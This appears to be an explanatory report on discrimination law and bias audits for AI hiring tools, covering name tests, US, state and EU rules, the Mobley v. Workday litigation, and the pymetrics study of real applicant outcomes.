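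In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), civil servants challenged a test they had to pass to be promoted. Ethnic minority candidates passed at 40% of the rate of white candidates, and nobody knew why. The UK Supreme Court ruled that the claimants had to show that the test caused the disparity, but did not have to explain why it did. This should help applicants who challenge a language model, since even its developer may be unable to explain its scores.

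The laws also protect different characteristics. British law covers nationality as well as ethnic and national origin. The EU race directive excludes differences in treatment based on nationality, and Title VII covers national origin but not citizenship. If a tool marked down the accountant from Lagos for her Nigerian passport, she could bring a direct discrimination claim in Manchester. In Chicago, she would have to show under Title VII that the employer was using citizenship as a stand-in for national origin. None of these laws lists caste, but a British appeal tribunal held in *Chandhok v Tirkey* (2014) that it can fall within ethnic origin.

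### What a name test can show in a legal case

A name test works much like a test for causation in a disparate-treatment case. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the US Supreme Court explained that one can find a cause under Title VII by changing one thing at a time and seeing whether the outcome changes. Since 1991, an employer has also been liable if race was just one of several motivating factors.

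A name test reveals much less about disparate impact. Suppose a tool ignores names, so a name test would find no gap, but it selects half of the applicants with American degrees and a tenth of those with foreign ones. If 950 of 1,000 American-born applicants and 60 of 200 Nigerian-born applicants have American degrees, the tool selects 480 of the American-born applicants (48%) and 44 of the Nigerian-born ones (22%). The impact ratio is 0.46.

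Disparate treatment can also occur without disparate impact, and equal selection rates do not excuse it. If Nigerian-born applicants were better qualified than the other applicants, a tool could mark down every Nigerian name and still select both groups at the same rate.

An auditor who varies the degree instead of the name can show that foreign degrees lower scores. That helps establish causation in a disparate-impact case, but the auditor also needs to know how many real applicants in each group have such degrees.

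Turning the gap from a name test into an impact ratio can be misleading, because the result depends heavily on how selective the tool is. The 2.12-point gap that Gao and colleagues found for GPT-3.5-turbo gives very different ratios at different selection rates:

| Selection rate for white names | Selection rate for Black names | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.88% | 0.58 |
| 10% | 7.88% | 0.79 |
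| 20% | 17.88% | 0.89 |
| 50% | 47.88% | 0.96 |
| 92% | 89.88% | 0.98 |

GPT-3.5-turbo accepted about nine in ten applicants, so its actual ratio was near the bottom of the table. An employer with a stricter cutoff would have to run the test again, because the gap might not stay at 2.12 points.

In the experiments with human employers, the callback rates in Boston and Chicago give a ratio of 0.67, while those in the study of 108 large companies give 0.92. Both experiments found evidence of disparate treatment, although only the Boston and Chicago ratio is below 0.8. An employer that rejects even one applicant because of race cannot use the four-fifths rule as a defense, so an auditor should not use 0.8 as the pass mark for a name test.

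Most recent models have slightly favored Black or female names, and white and male applicants can sue over that too. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court held that members of majority groups don't have to meet a higher standard of proof under Title VII. Olson and Savage (2026) report in *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* that EEOC chair Andrea Lucas has urged white men to bring complaints.

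A name test can't establish why a tool rejected a particular applicant. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted some profiles only under the white name and others only under the Black name, so any one rejection may reflect random variation. This kind of evidence better supports a claim about an employer's general practice.

### Whether a model's response to a name counts as intent

American courts usually describe disparate treatment as intentional discrimination. A language model has no motive in the ordinary sense, and an employer may not know that its tool responds to names. The employer could therefore argue that nobody intended to treat anyone differently.

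The best reply comes from cases where employers discriminated without hostility. In *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the department required women to make larger pension contributions because women live longer on average. The statistic was correct, and nobody claimed the department disliked women. The Supreme Court still found discrimination because the department would have treated each woman differently if she had been a man. By the same reasoning, a tool that gives an applicant a lower score because of her Nigerian name treats her worse because of her origin, whatever pattern in the training data produced the score.

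But the department in *Manhart* had written sex into its pension rules, whereas an employer that buys a language model has adopted no rule about names. The model may also be responding to social class or something else it infers from the name. The argument for intent is stronger if the employer keeps using the tool unchanged after seeing an audit that shows a gap.

British law puts less weight on motive. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council gave free swimming to people who had reached state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. The council meant to help pensioners, but the House of Lords found direct discrimination because a 61-year-old man would have swum for free if he had been a woman. But when a criterion is not openly discriminatory, British courts look at the decision-maker's conscious or unconscious reasons, and it is unclear how they would apply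 this test to software.

A disparate impact claim could resolve the problem, because the plaintiff would not need to prove intent. An employer would struggle to show that a preference for English names is job-related. Even the Office of Legal Counsel, which wants to narrow this kind of liability, would keep it for practices with no plausible connection to the job. A case might depend on how the court defines the practice. The tool's response to names has no connection to accounting, but the employer would probably argue that the practice is the use of the whole tool, which is connected to the job.

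### Whether correcting a tool is itself discrimination

An employer whose tool selects 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants might lower the cutoff for Black applicants until the ratio of the two rates reaches 0.8. This would almost certainly be illegal, because the 1991 Act forbids employers to adjust scores or use different cutoffs by race, color, religion, sex or national origin on employment-related tests. Instructing a model to favor women, as researchers did in the PNAS study of résumés across 98 occupations, would be disparate treatment of men.

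Discarding test results because of a racial disparity can also be illegal. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven, Connecticut, had given firefighters promotion exams. On the captain's exam, 64% of white candidates passed, compared with 37.5% of Black and Hispanic candidates, a ratio of 0.59. The city feared a disparate-impact suit and threw out the results. The Supreme Court ruled that this was disparate treatment of the candidates who had passed. An employer may discard results for this reason only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. A low ratio is not enough, because the employer might still show that the exam was job-related and that no equally good alternative existed.

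The majority in *Ricci* also wrote that employers may consider, before they give a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. This makes it much safer to audit a tool before using it on real applicants than to change the results afterward. Some corrections apply the same procedure to everyone without using an applicant's group, such as removing names or making the edit that Karvonen and Marks made to their models' internal calculations. Both aim to make the tool treat equal applicants equally, rather than to produce a particular mix of hires.

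The Office of Legal Counsel takes a stricter view, arguing that an employer discriminates intentionally if it adopts a neutral policy in order to change the racial balance. On that view, switching to an equally accurate tool because it rejects fewer Black applicants might be illegal. This is hard to reconcile with the third step in the 1991 Act, which makes an employer liable for refusing such an alternative, and with the Office's own treatment of a refusal as possible evidence of discrimination.

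For decades, employers that deliberately favored underrepresented groups could cite the EEOC's 1979 guidelines on affirmative action. The agency rescinded them on June 29, 2026, effective July 6. According to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026), employers can no longer defend themselves by showing that they relied on the guidelines in good faith. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) notes that the rescission did not overturn the Supreme Court decisions that allow some voluntary affirmative action plans.

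### The case against disparate-impact liability

The US government now opposes much of the law on disparate impact. In Executive Order 14281, signed in April 2025 and quoted in a Justice Department press release, President Trump objected that disparate-impact liability creates "a near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever groups have different outcomes. The EEOC later asked the department whether Title VII's disparate-impact provisions were constitutional as the agency applied them. On June 9, 2026, the department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, answered that they were not.

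The Office of Legal Counsel starts from the principle that the Constitution guarantees equal treatment, not equal results. Nearly every hiring requirement affects some group more than another, so an employer that could be liable for any disparity has a reason to make decisions by race until the numbers match, as New Haven did. The government can't order employers to discriminate, so it can't pressure them to do so. To avoid striking down the statute, the Office proposes to treat a disparity only as possible evidence of hidden intentional discrimination. It relies partly on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court narrowed a similar provision of the Voting Rights Act in this way.

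Its reading would change each step of a disparate-impact case:

| Step | Under the statute and Guidelines | Under the Office's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The plaintiff identifies the practice that causes the disparity | The plaintiff must also set out facts showing the cause when filing the suit |
| Justification | The employer proves the practice is job-related and necessary, usually by validating it | The employer shows that it is a reasonable way to serve a valid purpose |
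| Alternative | The plaintiff identifies an equally effective practice with less impact | The plaintiff loses if the cost or effectiveness of the alternative is reasonably debatable |

The change to the justification would matter most for screening tools. The Office presumes that aptitude tests, SAT scores and background checks are job-related. If courts extended that presumption to AI scores, an employer might never have to show that its tool predicts performance. The Office also objects to the burden of validation under the Guidelines, which list 34 essential documentation items for criterion validity, 19 for content validity and 25 for construct validity.

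SIOP (2025), the American society of industrial and organizational psychologists, had argued for keeping the Guidelines. It warned that without them "merit" could mean whatever an individual manager wanted, and cited research in which well-designed, validated procedures raised productivity by 20–50%. Such gains are a good reason to validate a tool but a weaker reason to require validation by regulation, since employers could get them by validating voluntarily.

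### The reply from former agency leaders

On July 1, 2026, former EEOC officials, including former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a rebuttal, which Husch Blackwell summarizes. They argue that since 1964 Title VII has banned not only intentional discrimination but also practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities. They object that the Office relies heavily on Justice Scalia's solo concurrence in *Ricci* and gives no evidence that the law pressures employers into race-based decisions. They also consider *Callais* a poor guide to employment law because it concerned how electoral districts are drawn.

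The former officials add that disparate-impact law is one of the few legal reasons for employers to check what automated tools do. That is why the law matters for AI hiring, but it doesn't affect whether the law is constitutional.

The former officials have the better argument on the text of the statute. The 1991 Act requires the employer to "demonstrate" that a practice is job-related, and defines that word as carrying the burden of persuasion. A presumption in the employer's favor is hard to reconcile with that burden. The Office's account of *Griggs* is also strained. It suggests that the Court saw a serious risk of intentional discrimination at Duke Power, but the Court wrote that Congress was concerned with the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation behind them.

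The Office has a stronger case when it predicts what the Supreme Court might do. *Ricci* left the constitutional question open. In a 2015 housing case, the Court allowed disparate-impact claims but warned that basing liability on a statistical disparity alone would raise serious constitutional questions. After *Callais*, the Court could well narrow Title VII too, but until it does, the lower courts have to follow its existing decisions.

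The Office's opinion covers only Title VII. It does not address disparate impact in age discrimination, which falls under a separate law, and so does not apply to the age claims in *Mobley v. Workday*, a leading suit over AI screening.

### Whether the Uniform Guidelines are still in force

The EEOC has planned two rules to end the Guidelines. One would rescind the interpretive part, including the standards for validation. According to the law firm Ogletree, the government's regulatory agenda in July 2026 set a target of November 2026 for issuing the final rule and January 2027 for it to take effect. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC sent the rescission to the White House for review in October. By early December there was no public sign that the agency had issued it, so the EEOC's version of the Guidelines appears to remain in force. A final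 rule would have to appear in the Federal Register, where employers can look for it under the identifier 3046-AB43.

The other rule would end the duty to keep records of how selection procedures affect applicants by race, sex and ethnicity, but it has to go through public comment first. Meanwhile, on June 24, 2026, the White House approved the existing recordkeeping requirements until June 30, 2029, according to DirectEmployers (2026).

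Other agencies have moved faster:

| Agency | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| EEOC, interpretive part | Final rescission under way, with no sign of publication |
| EEOC, recordkeeping | In force, with a planned proposal to rescind |
| Labor Department | Rescinded its version for federal contractors from October 26, 2026 |
| Office of Personnel Management | Removed references from federal hiring rules from July 31, 2026 |
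| Justice Department | Opinion calls the Guidelines unconstitutional |

The Labor Department made its change in OFCCP's *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations*, a final rule that also ended federal contractors' duty to prepare affirmative action plans based on race and sex. The personnel office's change affects federal agencies but has little practical effect on private employers, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*.

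### Agency policy, the statute and private suits

The EEOC can change how it enforces Title VII, but it can't repeal the disparate-impact provisions that Congress added in 1991. The agency intends to concentrate on disparate treatment and to rely on disparate impact as little as possible, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative Targeting Reporting Requirements* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Eliminates Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance* reports that the agency withdrew its guidance on arrest and conviction records in October 2026. An employer that filters out everyone with a criminal record now has less reason to expect an EEOC investigation, but a rejected applicant can still sue over the filter.

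Private suits were already important because the EEOC takes few cases to court. It receives more than 88,000 complaints a year (Olson and Savage) but filed about 97 lawsuits on substantive issues in the year to September 2026 (Littler, 2026). State agencies can also enforce state laws, some of which are stricter than Title VII.

The EEOC plans to rescind its 1980 guidelines on national origin, which is also relevant to cross-cultural audits. Those guidelines presume that rules requiring employees to speak only English can violate Title VII. According to Seyfarth, the agency argues that the 1991 Act requires the plaintiff to prove a disparate impact. Employees could still challenge a language rule without the guidelines, but they would have to prove its effect on their group.

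Ending the Uniform Guidelines could even make disparate impact cases harder for employers to defend. As Ogletree points out, the statute provides the business necessity defense, but the Guidelines supplied the accepted way to prove it. An employer that validated its tool under the Guidelines could expect courts to recognize the method. Without them, it would still have to justify a tool with a disparate impact, and courts might keep using the old standards.

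In July 2026 the EEOC's commissioners also voted 2–1 to propose ending the annual reports in which larger employers break down their workforce by race and sex. Olson and Savage report that Lucas argued the reports may encourage employers to discriminate in order to diversify, while former Democratic commissioners said the agency would lose a way to detect discrimination. The reports cover employees, not applicants, so they don't show whom a screening tool rejected. Employers need their own applicant records for that. Ogletree advises keeping these records even if the federal requirement ends, because they may be the best evidence an employer has if a rejected applicant sues.

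## Legal duties to audit and liability for hiring tools

Title VII can make an employer liable for a discriminatory screening tool, but it doesn't require anyone to audit the tool beforehand. New York City requires an audit. The US states that regulate AI hiring have mostly required notices and records or specified who is liable. Starting in December 2027, the European Union will require vendors to look for bias. Courts are deciding whether rejected applicants can sue a tool's vendor, most prominently in *Mobley v. Workday*.

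### New York City's Local Law 144

Under New York City's Local Law 144, an employer may use an "automated employment decision tool" for a job in the city only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. The detailed rules took effect on July 5, 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*.

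The law covers tools that use machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI to produce a score, classification or recommendation. The output must also "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, according to the definition quoted by CIO Dive. The city interprets that phrase to cover only employers that rely on the output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or let it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer whose recruiters treat the score as one factor among several can decide that the law doesn't apply, even if those recruiters read only the highest-scoring applications.

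The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two, though the audit may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, according to JD Supra's *NYC Publishes Final Rule for AEDT Law and Identifies New Enforcement Date*. For a tool that only scores applicants, the ratio uses scoring rates instead of selection rates. A group's scoring rate is the share of its members who score above the overall median.

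The median may be far from the score an applicant needs to get an interview. Suppose 330 of 600 white applicants (55%) and 170 of 400 Black applicants (42.5%) score above the median. The published ratio is 0.77 (42.5% / 55%). If the employer interviews only the 50 highest scorers, and 42 of them are white and 8 are Black, the ratio for interviews is 0.29 (2% / 7%), which the law doesn't require the employer to publish.

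Local Law 144 also sets no pass mark. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although a rejected applicant could use the figure in a Title VII case. The law uses broad American racial and ethnic categories, so an audit would count the accountant from Lagos with every other Black applicant and put applicants from Mumbai and Seoul in the same group. It would not cover religion, caste, language or nationality.

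### When test data can replace real applicants

The audit normally uses historical data, meaning records of real applicants. An employer can use other employers' records if it has never used the tool or if it also contributes its own records. Test data are allowed only when there are too few available records for a statistically significant audit. According to Seyfarth, the published summary must then explain why the auditor didn't use historical data and how they obtained the test data.

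AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* reproduces the city's rule, which defines test data as audit data that are not historical. That seems broad enough to include synthetic applicants. An independent auditor of a new tool could put names from every required group on matched résumés and calculate the ratios from the results. But a name test reveals little about disparate impact, so the employer would have complied with the law without learning how the tool affects real applicants.

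### What the state comptroller found

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. City officials had found one problem among 32 companies, while the comptroller's auditors found 17 possible violations, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The review called enforcement "ineffective" and criticized how the city handled complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

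The 17 possible violations were unproven, and one company could account for several, so they don't show that half the companies broke the law. The cases illustrate how hard the law is to enforce from outside a company. The city had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). An employer with no audit on its website may be breaking the law or may not use a covered tool, and the city has to determine which before it can impose fines of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

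### California, Illinois, Colorado and Connecticut

None of these four states requires employers to publish a bias audit like New York City's.

| State | Effective date | Main provisions for hiring tools |
|---|---|---|
| California | October 1, 2025 | Bans discriminatory use of automated systems; requires employers to keep related records for four years |
| Illinois | January 1, 2026 | Bans AI use with a discriminatory effect; requires notice to applicants |
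| Connecticut | October 1, 2026 | Employers can't use AI as a defense to a discrimination claim |
| Colorado | January 1, 2027 | Requires notices, explanations of adverse decisions and a chance for human review |

California comes closest to rewarding employers for auditing. Its civil rights regulations make evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to a discrimination claim. A court can consider how recent and thorough the testing was, what it found and how the employer responded. An employer that found a gap and did nothing could therefore be worse off for having tested. From January 2027, separate privacy regulations will require larger businesses to notify applicants about some automated decisions.

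The Illinois law applies to AI that "has the effect" of discriminating, so applicants there don't have to prove intent, whatever happens in the federal dispute over disparate impact. It also bars employers from using zip codes as a proxy for a protected group. An auditor could test for this by changing only the zip code on a résumé.

Colorado passed a much stricter law in 2024 that would have required employers to complete impact assessments and take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Legislators postponed it, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law focused on disclosure. The new law had not taken effect by early December.

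Federal law doesn't let employers escape liability by handing hiring decisions to someone else, so Connecticut's law mainly removes an argument that was already weak. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, describes Connecticut's rule as the strictest on employer liability in any state, which probably overstates the change.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act classifies systems for filtering job applications or evaluating candidates as high-risk. Most duties fall on the provider, usually the vendor, which must manage risks throughout the system's life, examine its data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, document how the system works and design it so that people can oversee it. For hiring tools, providers assess their own compliance instead of using an outside auditor.

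Employers have to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the tool, keep its logs for at least six months and inform applicants. These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2, 2027, in an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. A ban on using AI to infer emotions in the workplace has applied since February 2025, and the European Commission's guidelines extend it to recruitment. The ban would cover a video tool that claims to detect nervousness from an applicant's face.

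The Act doesn't prescribe an impact ratio, and one would be hard to calculate for ethnicity because many European employers hold no records of applicants' ethnicity. Matched applications may therefore be one of the more practical ways to look for ethnic bias, but a provider that used them would still have to examine its data and meet the Act's other requirements.

A name test alone would therefore satisfy an audit duty only in New York City, and only for a tool with too few real records to audit. In California, it could help an employer defend against a claim of disparate treatment, but it would help little against a claim of disparate impact. The Illinois, Colorado and Connecticut laws do not require an audit.

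### Mobley v. Workday and the vendor as agent

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs at many companies through its platform and had been rejected every time. Workday was not the employer for any of these jobs, so the court had to decide whether discrimination law applied to it.

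In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that a vendor of hiring software could be liable for discrimination as an employer's agent (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, 2024). The federal laws on race, age and disability discrimination define "employer" to include an employer's agents, and a vendor can be an agent if employers hand it a traditional hiring function, such as rejecting applicants. Lin contrasted this with an employer that uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birthdate and remove everyone over 40. The spreadsheet's maker would not be an agent, because its software would play no part in deciding whom to reject.

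To show why the agent theory mattered, she imagined a vendor that secretly designs a tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. An employer that didn't know about the design could not be liable for intentional discrimination, so without that theory nobody would be liable.

Lin dismissed Mobley's claim that Workday had discriminated intentionally. Under binding precedent, knowing that a policy harms a group is not the same as intending the harm. This makes disparate treatment harder to prove against a vendor that merely keeps selling a tool after an audit finds a gap. The disparate-impact claims survived, but only because Lin had to assume at that stage that Mobley's allegations were true.

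### From one applicant to 15,000

In May 2025, Lin preliminarily certified a nationwide collective for the age claim. It covers applicants aged 40 and over who have used Workday's platform since September 24, 2020, and were "denied employment recommendations". Unlike members of a typical class action, they must opt in to take part.

Workday's Candidate Skills Match feature compares an applicant's skills with the job posting and rates the match as strong, good, fair or low. Workday argued that it didn't recommend anyone, but Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote in the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) that a "low" rating could count as the denial of a recommendation. She also held that members of the collective didn't have to show they were qualified for each job, because the injury in a claim that seeks to stop the practice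 is having to compete on unequal footing.

In March 2026, Judge Lin rejected Workday's argument that only employees, not job applicants, can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age law (Bussing, *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*). Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have taken Workday's view, so the issue could become a strong ground for appeal. In July, Lin refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

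On June 22, 2026, Judge Lin allowed claims against Workday to proceed under California's anti-discrimination law, Reuters reported in Claims Journal (*Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). The plaintiffs had alleged that Workday designed and ran its tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Lin held the law could apply to that conduct even if the applicants lived elsewhere, and that Workday could be liable for its own conduct whether or not its customers were. She dismissed one plaintiff's claim of discrimination against Asian Americans for a procedural reason, which was that the plaintiff had added it without permission.

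The plaintiffs asked on September 14 to bring class claims for Black applicants, women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. Workday opposed that request on November 10 and asked the court to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

### Evidence that the software caused a rejection

The plaintiffs rely partly on the number and timing of rejections. Mobley applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m. His résumé listed Morehouse, a historically Black college, which could have revealed his race. The plaintiffs also allege that Workday trains its AI on employers' existing staff and so reproduces past bias, which Workday disputes, according to *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* (2026), an article from Columbus' BIN 1230 that relays Reuters reporting.

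A rejection at 1:50 a.m. is good evidence that the decision was automated but weak evidence that it was biased. The employer may have set a rule that rejected anyone without a certain license, in which case Workday's software would have worked like the spreadsheet in Lin's example.

The number of rejections is also hard to interpret. The plaintiffs cite testimony that Workday's platform handled more than 356 million applications and 27 million job offers in 2024, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If every application independently had that chance of success, about one in 2,700 people who applied for 100 jobs would get no offers. If the chance were 2%, which is plausible for popular jobs, 13% would get none. One person's applications also aren't independent, since the same weakness in a résumé can lead every employer to reject it. Mobley's record was enough to let the case continue,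 but it doesn't establish whether the rejections were due to race, age or disability rather than something else.

Workday's filings, summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), make several arguments about causation:

- For most members of the collective, there is no evidence that its AI scored them at all.
- Recruiters and managers at each employer decide whom to reject.
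- The challenged features came from two companies, used different training data and depend on each customer's settings.
- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age and declined to give an opinion on causation.

Workday also points out that plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on a challenged feature and nearly 500 that had not. This shows that people can be rejected many times without the AI features, but not that the features have no effect. If the features raised the rejection rate for older applicants from 90% to 95%, plaintiffs would still report rejections from both kinds of employer. Measuring the effect would require comparing the rejection rates of older and younger applicants at both kinds of employer, with successful applicants included in the data.

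The plaintiffs have had trouble getting such data. On May 29, 2026, a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data because Workday had no legal right to obtain it on demand. Some customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for the data. The judge also ruled that attorney-client privilege protected Workday's own bias tests, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. The privilege applied because Workday's lawyers had chosen the data, the tests were for legal advice, and Workday had not given the data to a regulator. The plaintiffs still have to prove their case, but the missing evidence doesn't show that the tools are fair.

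The ruling gives vendors a reason to run audits through their lawyers. An employer that used such an audit as a defense in California would probably have to disclose it, so vendors may keep unfavorable results private and publish favorable ones.

A test with matched résumés could help show causation. An expert could run Mobley's résumé through Candidate Skills Match, then run it again with Morehouse replaced by a comparable college or with a later graduation year. The résumé listing Morehouse might not score lower, since language models favored Morehouse applicants in Karvonen and Marks' tests. Even a clear result would show only how these changes affected the score. The plaintiffs would still need employers' records to show how the score affected rejections.

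### Whether invented applicants can support a legal claim

The US government has relied on a matched application in a case about automated hiring. The EEOC sued iTutorGroup, a tutoring company whose software automatically rejected women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) notes that the software didn't need AI to do this, because applicants had entered their birthdates. According to the EEOC's complaint, one rejected woman applied again with the same details but a more recent birthdate, and the company offered her an interview. iTutorGroup settled in 2023.

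That woman was a real applicant. To have standing to sue in federal court, a person must have suffered a concrete injury that the court can remedy. An invented applicant can't sue, and a researcher who submits one has not lost a job.

The law is less settled when a real person applies as a tester without wanting the job. In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), the Supreme Court let a Black tester sue over false information about available apartments because the Fair Housing Act gave her a right to the truth. In *Fair Employment Council v. BMC Marketing* (1994), the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against job testers under the version of Title VII that applied before 1991. In *Kyles v. J.K. Guardian Security Services* (2000), the federal appeals court in Chicago used reasoning similar to that in *Havens* to let job testers sue under Title VII.

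*Kyles* may also be a weaker precedent than it was. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person does not have standing to sue just because a defendant violated a statute. The Court agreed to consider tester standing in a disability case, *Acheson Hotels v. Laufer*, but dismissed the case in 2023 without deciding the issue. Lin's "unequal footing" theory doesn't clearly help testers either, since she tied it to people who intend to apply for jobs again.

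For now, synthetic applicants are more useful as evidence in a real applicant's case than as the basis for a separate case. In the EU, an equality body would not have to find a rejected applicant first if national law lets it sue on its own. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Feryn* (2008), a case brought by a Belgian equality body, that direct discrimination can exist without an identifiable victim.

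### Submitting test applications to live systems

Many job sites prohibit false information and fake accounts. American researchers worried that breaking these terms could be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which bans unauthorized access to computers. In *Sandvig v. Barr*, researchers who wanted to test hiring sites with fictitious job-seekers and employers challenged the law. A federal court in Washington, D.C. ruled in 2020 that merely violating a public website's terms does not violate the Act, so the planned research was not criminal. The court therefore dismissed the case without deciding whether the First Amendment protected the research.

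The decision doesn't bind other courts, but later developments support it. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read the Act as covering entry into off-limits parts of a computer system, not the use of permitted access for a forbidden purpose. It left open whether a contract alone can put a system off limits. In 2022 the Justice Department said it would not bring charges merely because someone had created fictional accounts on hiring sites in breach of the sites' terms. Getting around a password or a technical block would be much riskier than filling in a public form.

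Researchers can still face civil claims. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, an appeals court found in 2022 that collecting public profiles probably did not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but a trial court later ruled that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, in part by using fake accounts. Researchers who submit made-up applications face another risk, because employers' forms often ask applicants to certify that their information is true. Testing a separate copy of the tool with the vendor's permission avoids most of these problems, though researchers need an agreement that lets them publish what they find.

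## Outcomes of real applicants screened by deployed tools

Matched applications show how a tool responds to fictitious applicants. To see which real applicants pass, researchers need records that employers and vendors seldom share. The first large study of such records comes from pymetrics, a vendor whose models scored applicants on how they played online games.

Bommasani and colleagues analyzed 4,197,168 applications that 3,372,132 people submitted for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The jobs ranged from moving materials by hand to financial analysis. The data agreement allowed pymetrics to remove confidential company information before publication, but not to block the findings.

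### Selection rates by position

Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of applications from white applicants, 56.8% from Hispanic applicants, 53.3% from Asian applicants and 52.5% from Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.90 (52.5 / 58.3), above the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule. Researchers at pymetrics had previously published similar aggregate results. Sarah Bana, who co-wrote the new study, told HR Dive that its findings surprised her given those earlier audits.

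US guidelines on adverse impact apply to each job separately, so Bommasani and colleagues repeated the calculation for every position where at least 30 applicants had reported their race. They flagged a position if a group's ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant, then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to account for the many tests.

| Group | Positions with enough data | Flagged before correction | Flagged after correction | Share of the group's applications sent to those positions |
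|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

Chance is unlikely to explain the result for Black applicants. After the correction, only about four of the 82 flagged positions should be false findings. The method makes gaps look somewhat larger than they are because it compares each group with the group that did best in that position, whose rate is often high partly by luck. But the same method flagged only six positions for Hispanic applicants, and there were almost as many Hispanic applicants as Black applicants.

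Black applicants sent 39,986 applications to the 82 flagged positions. If they had been selected at the same rate as the most-selected group, 11,513 more of those applications would have succeeded, an average gap of about 29 percentage points. For Asian applicants, the shortfall in flagged positions was 29,320 out of 115,317 applications, or about 25 points. Asian applicants had the largest shortfall by number of applications, as HR Dive reports. As a share of all the applications each group sent, including those to positions that weren't flagged, the shortfall was about twice as large for Black applicants (7.5%) as for Asian applicants (3.8%).

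Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a plain-language summary of the study by the same researchers, reports that 26% of Black applicants applied to a flagged position. In the paper, 26% is the share of applications, and the share of applicants is 31%.

Gaps between men and women were much rarer. After correction, 17 positions showed adverse impact on women and one on men.

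### How pooling hides a gap

Suppose a vendor screens applicants for a warehouse job and a finance job, and 500 Black and 500 white people apply for each:

| Position | Black applicants selected | White applicants selected | Lower rate divided by higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 350 of 500 (70%) | 250 of 500 (50%) | 0.71 |
| Finance | 250 of 500 (50%) | 350 of 500 (70%) | 0.71 |
| Both together | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 1.00 |

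Selection rates for both jobs fail the four-fifths rule, against Black applicants in finance and in their favor in the warehouse, but the pooled rates are equal. The vendor's higher selection rate for Black applicants in the warehouse does not help a Black applicant who wants to work in finance.

Dilution is a better explanation than cancellation for why the pooled pymetrics figures looked acceptable. A 29-point gap on 26% of Black applicants' applications, and no gap on the rest, would average about 7.5 points, not far from the actual pooled gap of 5.8. Stanford HAI uses an example of cancellation to explain the results, but cancellation was probably not the main reason, because only four positions showed adverse impact on white applicants.

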